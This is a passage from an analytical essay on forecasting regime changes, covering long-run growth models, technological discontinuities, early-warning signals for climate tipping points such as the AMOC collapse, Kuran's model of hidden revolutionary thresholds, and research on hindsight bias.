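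Yudkowsky distinguished categories based on observed similarities from those based on causes. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it has killed other people, or by knowing what it does to the connection between nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen anyone drink it. He argued that a category as broad as Hanson's needs causal reasoning to show that its members belong together, and that people with different ideas about causes will draw different categories.

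Hanson replied in the comments that his abstractions came from the literature on economic growth and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". He thought the distinguishing feature of Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speed-up caused by a new channel of feedback. For systems of that kind, he again appealed to the decades of testing behind growth theory. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's category, "optimization process", was also very broad.

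Hanson's defence is only partly convincing. Economists had tested models of exponential growth, and several had modelled the Industrial Revolution. But his forecast also depends on the idea that each transition brings a speed-up of similar size. Hanson wrote in the paper that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally modelled long-term history as a sequence of exponential modes. The idea had therefore not had the decades of vetting he described, and two or three cases would hardly have been enough to vet it.

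Yudkowsky's objection has limits too. Hanson stated what his cases had in common, a sudden rise in the growth rate, so others could check his numbers. A forecaster who rejects every category because the next event will be unlike the others loses a source of evidence, even if a weak one.

The number of past transitions also depends on the growth curve one expects within a regime. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that assumption, he finds changes of pace around 1650, 1830 and 1930, whereas Hanson's preferred model has a single gradual transition over that period. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report in *Is Growth Additive?* that professional forecasts of productivity also fit the additive model. Productivity differs from world product, but a forecaster who accepted these results would have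 a different set of transitions to learn from.

It is harder to decide whether a new development belongs in the class of fundamental transitions at all. Hanson wrote that the world economy had seen thousands of large changes, of which only a handful were fundamental. Many industries grow much faster than the economy around them, and nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Someone watching a new industry can compare it with the few that changed the growth of everything or with the many that did not. Her forecast could be an enormous change or almost none, depending on which group she uses, and she cannot choose the group from Hanson's growth rates.

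### Roodman's random growth model

Roodman avoided the need to pick out transitions by using a single process for the whole of history. His model is roughly

growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + ε

Here y is world product, s and B are constants, δ is a steady gain or loss, and ε is a random shock. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above 0, a larger economy tends to grow faster, as in the 1960 population equation. Each shock changes the economy's size and therefore its later growth, so a plague or early invention can have effects for centuries.

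Roodman fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, over which world product rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives B, the exponent on output in the main part of the growth rate, as 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a tenfold increase in output raises this part of the growth rate about 3.5-fold.

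Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from the starting point, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In the simulations that start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. The estimated chance of avoiding infinite output was about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make it avoidable.

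He did not take this literally. He noted that real investment takes time, that people would change how much they consume and invest, and that energy and natural resources are limited. In a related model that included a resource used up by production, output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either explode or implode.

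To test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break, Roodman compared each observation with forecasts based only on earlier data. Even a good fit to the whole record could not show this, because the fit included the Industrial Revolution. For 1820, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model and did the same for 1870, and so on up to 2019.

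The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the earlier acceleration. If the model were right, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Roodman checked 14 observations, so such a run could have started in several places, and the chance of finding one somewhere is about 1 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that the process changed in the nineteenth century, and that a single equation with random shocks does not fully describe it.

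A forecaster in 1700 would have predicted the date of the next transition better with Roodman's model than with Hanson's method, because Roodman's model did not rule out a large acceleration within the next century. But using the model, she would have put the chance of output as high as it was in 1820 at only about 5 per cent, and she would not have expected a century of unusually fast growth.

The recent errors go the other way. Roodman found four low values in a row since 1990, and the technical paper describes observations since 1960 as low. After the nineteenth century, growth sped up less than the model implied. This also affects the 2047 date. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median year of infinity was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, it was 2022, which has already passed.

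### How good are the ancient data?

Both models depend on estimates for periods when nobody measured the world's population or output. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, reviewed the evidence on growth before modern times and argued that the ancient estimates are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated steadily over thousands of years. Growth may instead have changed in a few episodes, with long periods of little change between them.

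Roodman's own description of the data supports this concern. Historians of population have largely copied and adjusted one another's estimates, so agreement among the estimates is weak evidence of their accuracy. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. For many dates before 1500, Roodman had to fill in income per person by assuming that it grew in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. As a result, his series shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

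Roodman also found an apparent error in the estimate Hanson used of half a million people around 750,000 BC, which came from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the article's population density by its inhabited area and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily assumed that the article contained a mistake. Hanson's other early figure, 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence. Roodman pointed out that this figure measures only the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and that more people may have been alive.

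Such errors can greatly change the forecast date of a transition. If there were really 100,000 people two million years ago, the hunting mode had about 3.3 fewer doublings. Because farming's doubling time was 909 years, this moves the forecast for the industrial transition three thousand years earlier, from about AD 3240 to the third century.

Roodman's dates are more robust. When he multiplied his figures by up to 2.7, with the largest changes for the oldest data, the date at which his model reaches infinity moved from 2047 to 2043. When he divided them in the same way, it moved to 2050. But this check shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so we learn little from it about whether growth rose smoothly or in bursts. Our answer to that question depends on errors that differ from one date to the next.

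In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, which would make the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman thought the important question was whether B is above 0, since the extended curve goes to infinity for any positive value. His point is a good answer to a test of B = 1, but it does not make the ancient figures more reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the idea of accelerating growth in his own essays, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it.

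### Jumps in technology

Records of individual technologies offer more cases and often better data. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a technology is at 600 units and has been improving by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so progress is 95 years ahead of schedule. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

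The researchers found 88 substantial jumps from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They include the first pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, produced no jump in the measures they checked.

About a third of the trends that AI Impacts (2019) studied had at least one large, robust jump. The group was looking for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions from online questions, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, and had no formal procedure for choosing among them. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general.

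The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

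Progress may return to its old rate after a jump in a trend, so a jump is not necessarily a regime change. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it is correct, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should consider continued fast progress more likely. Looking for jumps can also miss a regime change. Land speed records went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164, but no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records.

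The average rate was about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a trend could therefore start with a chance of roughly 2 per cent that such a jump will occur in the next twenty years. The way the group selected trends inflates this estimate, but averaging over earlier centuries could make it too low for today, because most of the jumps came after 1800.

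Grace reports an average of 4.6 substantial jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. A forecaster has to decide which group her own trend belongs to before she can use either figure. Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump, but two trends are too few to conclude much about AI in general.

Such a rate cannot identify the year of a jump. For that, a forecaster needs to know about the underlying causes, and Grace gives an example where such knowledge could have worked. The speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic jumped in 1957 with the first intercontinental missile. An unpowered missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to travel that far, and rockets had been improving faster than aircraft for some time. Someone following both trends could have predicted that the record would jump once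 rockets had enough range. The record for crossing the Atlantic showed no sign of this beforehand, because rockets did not appear in it until they could make the crossing.

Hanson found a possible parallel in the economy. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. Journals were already growing at roughly the rate the whole economy would reach in the twentieth century. But Hanson chose journals already knowing how fast the economy would grow, and an observer in 1750 would have needed a reason to track them rather than any other fast-growing activity.

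## Warning signs before a shift, and shifts without them

Data sometimes show signs of a shift before it happens. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they move to a different state. A forecaster who measures how quickly the system recovers may notice that a threshold is near even if she doesn't know what is pushing the system towards it and the system's average level still looks normal.

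### Slower recovery

Let x be a system's distance from its usual level, and suppose that small random disturbances keep pushing it about:

x(t + 1) = c x(t) + noise, with c = e^(−m)

Here m is the recovery rate per step. If m is 1, 37 per cent of a disturbance remains after one step. If m is 0.1, 90 per cent remains, and the disturbance takes ten steps to fall to 37 per cent. The number c is also the autocorrelation of x, the correlation between one value and the next.

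Slow recovery makes the fluctuations larger too, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance s², the variance V of x settles where V = c²V + s², which gives

V = s² / (1 − c²)

As m falls from 1 to 0.1, c rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance rises from about 1.2 to 5.5 times s².

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that a wide class of systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a threshold, because the pull back towards their usual state weakens to nothing there. Researchers can test for this by disturbing a system slightly and timing its recovery. This is impractical in most natural systems, so they look for rising autocorrelation and variance in the ordinary fluctuations.

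One of their examples is a population that people harvest:

dN/dt = N(1 − N/10) − h N² / (N² + 1)

N is the size of the population and h is the intensity of harvesting. The table shows the level where the population settles for four values of h, and how fast it returns there after a small disturbance. The last two columns use the formulas above, with one unit of time per step.

| h | Population | Recovery rate m | Autocorrelation c | Variance (multiple of s²) |
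|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 13.5 |

Once h passes about 2.604, the population can no longer hold its level and falls to 0.44. Between h = 2.5 and h = 2.6, it shrinks by only 14 per cent, but its variance more than quadruples. The variance therefore gives a much stronger warning than the population's size.

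Experimenters had already observed this slowing in lasers and nerve cells. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

The neighbouring lake makes this unusually good evidence, since weather would have affected both lakes. But the researchers were causing the change they were watching for, and the signs appeared when the food web was already reorganising. The experiment therefore strongly supports the theory, but gives less support to the hope of a warning before a change begins.

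Scheffer and colleagues also list cases outside experiments. One study found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and the variance of electrical signals from the brain can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. Financial markets are harder to predict, for a reason close to the Lucas critique. Once traders discover a reliable sign, they trade on it, and the pattern disappears.

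### What the signs require

The signs are statistical, so detecting them takes a lot of data. An estimate of the autocorrelation c from n observations has a standard error of about √((1 − c²)/n). Suppose an analyst compares two stretches of a record and wants their autocorrelations to differ by at least two standard errors of the difference. If m has fallen from 1 to 0.7, she needs about 390 observations in each stretch. If it has fallen from 1 to 0.1, she needs only about 15, though the formula is rough for samples that small. The signs are therefore easiest to detect shortly before the shift.

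Warning signs also depend on how the shift comes about. We can picture the system as a ball in a bowl, with another bowl beside it. If the first bowl gradually flattens, the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge until it no longer returns. The theory covers this case. But a hard knock can throw the ball out of a bowl whose shape has not changed. Jerking the bowl sideways can also leave the ball outside the rim, although a slow pull over the same distance would have carried it along. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) calls the knock noise-induced tipping and the jerk rate-induced tipping. He thinks rate-induced tipping is a serious possibility for the climate, because greenhouse gases are increasing quickly compared with the time the deep ocean takes to adjust.

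An outside event can also change conditions suddenly, as the rival bakery did. The owner's sales would have recovered from a rainy day just as fast in month 30 as in month 3. Scheffer and colleagues accept that early-warning signs cannot reveal this kind of shift.

False alarms are also possible. Variance rises if the disturbances become stronger, even if the system is as stable as before. Slowing can also occur near a threshold where the system becomes very sensitive but does not collapse. Boettiger and Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that researchers who pick out systems that collapsed by chance will find apparent warning signs in some of them.

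*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall rather than rise before a shift, because the potential well around the system's current state becomes narrower and steeper. The theory is reasonable, but it makes tests on past events easier to pass. An analyst who accepts either a rise or a fall as a warning, and decides which to expect after seeing the collapse, will nearly always find one.

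It is also unclear how many real systems have the required kind of threshold. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most studies of tipping in ecosystems rely on models, and a large review of field data rarely detected threshold responses. Some of those ecosystems may have had thresholds that the data were too poor to show.

### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

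During the last ice age, the climate repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a warmer one. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, checked whether any warning preceded these jumps, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. They began with two simulations. In one, a changing condition pushed the system towards a threshold, and variance and autocorrelation rose before it jumped. In the other, conditions stayed the same and a chance run of disturbances pushed the system across the threshold, and neither statistic rose beforehand.

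They then calculated the two statistics from a detailed Greenland ice core covering the last 60,000 years. They found no significant increase in either before any of the warmings, and their paper, subtitled "Early warning and wishful thinking", concluded that chance fluctuations had caused them.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also argued that a real warning must include rises in both variance and autocorrelation. In the model above, a fall in m from 1 to 0.1 makes the variance almost five times as large, unless the disturbances also weaken. To keep the variance level, s² would have to fall by 79 per cent as m fell. They thought this too great a coincidence, so they did not accept rising autocorrelation alone as evidence of an approaching threshold, although it was used as evidence in the study of eight ancient climate changes.

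*Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, another analysis of the same warmings, found weak warning signs when it pooled the events. Pooling can reveal a pattern that noise hides in each event. But researchers can pool the events only if they know when each warming began, because they use those dates to line up the records. An observer living before one of the warmings would have had a single record and no start date to line it up with.

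A forecaster can still estimate how often shifts caused by chance occur. The gaps between the warmings are consistent with a new one being equally likely in every year, however long ago the last one was. If warmings came every 2,000 years on average, the chance of one in the next century would be about 5 per cent. That estimate is useful, but it would not rise as a warming approached.

### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

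The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. The northward flow also brings salt, which helps the water sink, so a weaker flow can weaken itself further. Many climate models include a threshold at which fresh water, such as meltwater from ice, shuts the circulation down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has judged a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

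In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to estimate from observations when the collapse would happen. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the average change in global sea-surface temperature to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation in the resulting index have both been above their earlier range since about 1970.

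A warning is not yet a date. To get one, they assumed that the index follows the standard equation for a system near a threshold of this type:

dX = −(A(X − b)² + λ) dt + σ dB

X is the index, A, b and σ are constants, and dB is a random disturbance. λ is the changing condition, which nobody measured. It starts below zero, and the usual state disappears when it reaches zero. The recovery rate is 2√(A|λ|). If λ rises at a constant rate, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the tipping date.

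With one of the two methods, the recovery rate was about 3.1 per year until 1924 and the line reaches zero in 2057, which implies a rate of about 1.6 per year in 2020. If the true 2020 rate had been 20 per cent higher or lower, a line from the same starting point would have reached zero in 2084 or 2041.

For the harvested population, the predicted collapse point depends heavily on the assumption that the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. The recovery rate fell from 0.78 at h = 1 to 0.47 at h = 2. Extending a straight line through these rates puts the collapse at h = 3.5, while extending one through their squares puts it at 2.58, very close to the true 2.60. Using the squares works here because the population has the type of threshold the method assumes. Lohmann describes a simple model of the AMOC with a different type, in which the rate itself falls in a straight line.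 An analyst therefore needs to know the type of threshold to predict when it will be reached.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred their other method, which finds the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. It put the shift in 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. They said that this range holds only if the model is approximately correct. An earlier version of the paper gave 2057, with a range of 2034 to 2128. Subtracting the global temperature change once instead of twice moved the estimate from 2065 to 2123.

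By their calculations, such a warning is also useful for only about 40 years. Before that period, 50 years of data are too few to detect the rise in variance reliably. After it, a chance disturbance will probably tip the system before λ reaches zero.

### The reply of 2024

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the second method on series they had generated. One group came from a system with no threshold, in which the average drifted and the disturbances became more strongly correlated over time. The method gave a collapse date for every series because it assumes that a collapse is coming.

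They also used a simple ocean model that does have a threshold. The estimated dates were too early, yet the fitted equation matched the simulated series about as well as it matches the real Atlantic data. This suggests that the good match, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had treated as support for their estimate, is weak support.

The temperature records are another source of error. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so dataset compilers fill the gaps with statistical estimates, which tend to smooth out variation. As coverage improves, the variance can rise even if the ocean has not changed. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a dataset in which variance rises over the whole period, but Ben-Yami and colleagues did not find this rise in the other datasets they examined, and they consider it at least partly artificial.

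The same index calculated from other datasets gave estimated dates from the 2000s to the 3000s. When other temperature indices were also used, some dates were later than 4700, and some calculations showed no collapse at all. The earlier range of 2037 to 2109 covered only the uncertainty within one dataset, one index and one equation.

Ben-Yami and colleagues think these problems weaken the evidence of slower recovery much less than they weaken estimates of a collapse date, provided that researchers rely on autocorrelation or recovery rates and treat variance with caution. Earlier work by Ben-Yami had found a significant slowing of the AMOC's recovery even after allowing for errors in the data. Allowing for the same errors makes the estimated collapse dates range from 2050 to infinity. I think the observations are some evidence that the circulation has become less stable, but very little evidence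 about when, or whether, it will collapse.

### Later work on the Atlantic

Other researchers have looked for physical signs. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the AMOC collapse in a detailed climate model by adding fresh water. They proposed a warning sign based on how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, an amount that reaches a minimum before the collapse. They concluded that the present AMOC is on its way to tipping. The usual statistical signs gave results that depended on which part of the simulation they analysed.

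*Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a later ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the real current since 1993. A trend is weaker evidence of a coming collapse than a sudden jump, but a jump would be easy to recognise.

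*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds a loss of stability in the eastern part of the northern North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The two agree only when the models warm by more than the Paris climate agreement's limit. The paper interprets this to mean that the AMOC is too stable in the models, so the real threshold could come much earlier than in the models. If so, the panel's low estimate of the risk deserves less confidence, but the result still doesn't show when a shift would happen.

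Short records remain a problem. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used covers 150 years.

Slower recovery also gives little information about what follows the shift. In one of Lohmann's examples, water in the north sinks in two separate regions, and the circulation can stop in one and continue in the other. In simulations, the Greenland ice sheet likewise has four stable states, two of them with only the northern or only the southern part gone. A forecaster could detect the slowing and still not know which of these states was coming. She also can't check the method on earlier cases of the same kind, because nobody has yet observed a collapse caused by greenhouse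 gases.

### Programs that learn from simulated shifts

Machine learning can use more of the information in the data than variance and autocorrelation do. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on time series generated from randomly chosen equations. Some of the simulated systems were approaching a threshold of a known type, and others were not. The network learned to estimate which type of threshold, if any, lay ahead. Bury and colleagues then tested it on other models and on real data, including records of ancient climate changes.

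The network received only the system's fluctuations, not measurements of the changing condition. It could help predict what happens after a threshold, since some thresholds lead to a collapse and others to regular oscillations. But it learned from gradual approaches to a threshold. If a large shock or an outside event causes the shift, the fluctuations beforehand may contain no pattern that the network can recognise.

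In 2023, Dhruvit Patel and Edward Ott trained programs on data recorded before a particular system shifted, then used them to simulate the system through the shift and beyond. Such programs usually take the changing condition, or time as a substitute for it, as an extra input. Patel and Ott found that their programs often worked surprisingly well, but failed when the new behaviour was too different from anything in the data. Combining a program with an imperfect scientific model could help where neither worked alone.

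The extra input makes the task much easier. Suppose that harvesting rises from h = 1 to h = 2 over 20 years, and that a program receives both h and the population size. It can learn how recovery depends on h and may place the threshold near 2.6. If harvesting keeps rising at the same pace, the population will collapse in 12 years, but if the government stops the rise at 2.5, it won't collapse. The program can't predict from the fish population which will happen. If h had stayed at 2 throughout the record, the program could not have learned the effect of changing it.

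Early warning methods have so far succeeded mostly on artificial data. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that researchers have scarcely tested these methods on real data. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* notes that nobody can properly validate a model's prediction of a climate tipping point until the event has happened.

### Thresholds that people keep to themselves

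In politics, people may deliberately hide the condition that matters. In "Now Out of Never" (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain the revolutions of 1989. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had looked secure for decades, and most fell within a few months. Kuran argued that many people had privately opposed these governments but supported them in public because open opposition was dangerous. He called this preference falsification.

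In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before she will join. It depends on how much she dislikes the government, how much she minds pretending otherwise, and how much she fears punishment. Take ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Suppose that one person in a group of ten protests whatever the others do. Nobody else will join until 20 per cent of the group is protesting, so the protest stays at one person. Then the second person has a bad experience with an official, and her threshold for joining falls from 20 per cent to 10. She joins, which brings the total to 20 per cent, enough for the third person to join. That makes 30 per cent, enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

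The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46. A society with much lower thresholds can stay quiet:

0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20

Here the average is 18, but there is still only one protester. A forecaster with a perfect survey of average discontent would wrongly pick this group as the more likely to revolt. Predicting the outcome requires the whole list, and an error in the second number can change the answer from one protester to nine.

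She is unlikely to get the list. People who hide their opinions from the police have good reason to hide them from interviewers, and some may not know what they would do until the moment comes. The number of protesters does not help either, because it is one in both groups until the day of the revolt. Chance could also start a revolt in the first group. If someone joined the lone protester by mistake, 20 per cent would be protesting and the same cascade would follow.

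The revolt is easy to explain afterwards, because people no longer need to hide their grievances and evidence of discontent becomes plentiful. Some who had supported the old government now have a reason to claim that they never did. A historian can trace the cascade from one person to the next and find a sensible motive at each step. Real events also lowered people's thresholds for protest in 1989, such as the signs that Soviet troops would not intervene and the success of protests in neighbouring countries. But many of the grievances had existed through years of quiet, and the revolt itself revealed how close people had been to acting on them.

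Because nobody can observe the thresholds in Kuran's model, one can choose a list of them to fit any outcome, including no revolution at all. The model's fit to 1989 is therefore only slight evidence for it. The model also implies that such revolutions should surprise even the people who take part, which is a better test. In a survey soon after the Berlin Wall fell, most East Germans said that the revolution had surprised them, although they could easily have claimed foresight. The model does not rule out forecasts that do not depend on hidden opinions. For example, the sociologist Randall Collins had predicted the decline of Soviet power from the Soviet Union's strategic position.

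## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement and tests

Most East Germans said after 1989 that the revolution had surprised them. In experiments on hindsight bias, once people know an outcome, they are usually worse at recalling how uncertain they were before it, and they tend to think they would have foreseen it. An analyst who tests a forecasting method on a past regime change has the same problem, because she already knows what changed and when.

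### A war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on how knowing an outcome distorts judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, he describes giving students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains, but there were only about 12,000 Gurkhas.

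One group of students read the passage and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as true. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of them received false information. The table gives the average estimates, in per cent, from groups of 20 students.

| Ending | Students who were told no ending | Students who were told this ending |
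|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. That gave him 24 comparisons like those in the table. The estimate went up in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether the ending was true or false.

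The students also rated how much each part of the passage had mattered. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no ending rated its relevance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.8, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

A higher estimate after the event can be justified, because an outcome can be evidence about the process that produced it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two of each colour. The fifth ball is blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the probability of blue was 50 per cent before the fifth draw, and a sensible observer would put it at 57 per cent afterwards.

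Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who knew no ending, only slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Other students guessed what people who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

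Writers usually cite the war as the example, but the instruction to ignore the outcome worked fairly well there. Averaged over the four endings, the students' estimates were only about one point too high. The other three events account for most of the effect, though Fischhoff thought the difference between them and the war was probably chance.

### What people remember of their own forecasts

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of forecasts they had actually made. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months later, they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

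About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had to events they believed had not happened. For events they thought had occurred, 84 per cent of the students who answered after three to six months overstated their original estimates, compared with 67 per cent of those who answered after two weeks.

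The errors could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered value for each original estimate. According to that line, a student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance and later believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61 per cent. If she believed it had not happened, her remembered estimate stayed close to 20 per cent. The 61 per cent figure is uncertain because unlikely events seldom happened, so there were few such cases.

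Judging by their memories, the students had seldom been very surprised. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research body within the CIA, thinks intelligence analysts also rarely appear very surprised by events. A forecaster who keeps no written record will therefore tend to overrate her past forecasts and see less reason to change her methods.

### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

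Two reviews have pooled the experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as likely. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.36 to 0.42. At 0.39, about 65 per cent of people who don't know the outcome give it a lower probability than the average person who does.

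Both reviews found a larger effect for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. The bias is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the overall average when someone tests a model on a real historical event.

Recent replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated, with 890 participants, the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications. Chen and colleagues also repeated a later study in which people judged how predictable the results of scientific experiments were. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 for that replication, with 608 participants.

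Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the first of these experiments with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Combining all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its description is so similar that it may be the same study. Dividing a few hundred people among many groups gives imprecise results, so the effect in Brazil may have been too small for the test to detect. The bias seems well established, though its size varies with the people and the material.

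*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes between misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. The paper attributes these to different causes. People who learn an outcome connect it with what they already know, and recall facts that fit it more easily than facts that don't. They then look for an explanation, and the better the explanation, the more inevitable the event seems. People also mistake the ease of explaining an event for the ease of predicting it, and many would rather not believe that important events depend on chance.

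A surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. This effect matters most for regime changes, because large breaks are surprising and historians and economists spend years explaining them. By the time a researcher chooses the 2008 financial crisis as a test for her model, she has probably read several convincing accounts of why it happened.

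Roese and Vohs recommend "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, doctors read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, although they still showed some. The technique can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives, because they take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, so Roese and Vohs suggest two or three at most.

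Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Their average covers many techniques, so one of them may still work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 review, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. Expertise does not reliably protect people either. The 1991 review found a smaller bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 review found no relation with expertise.

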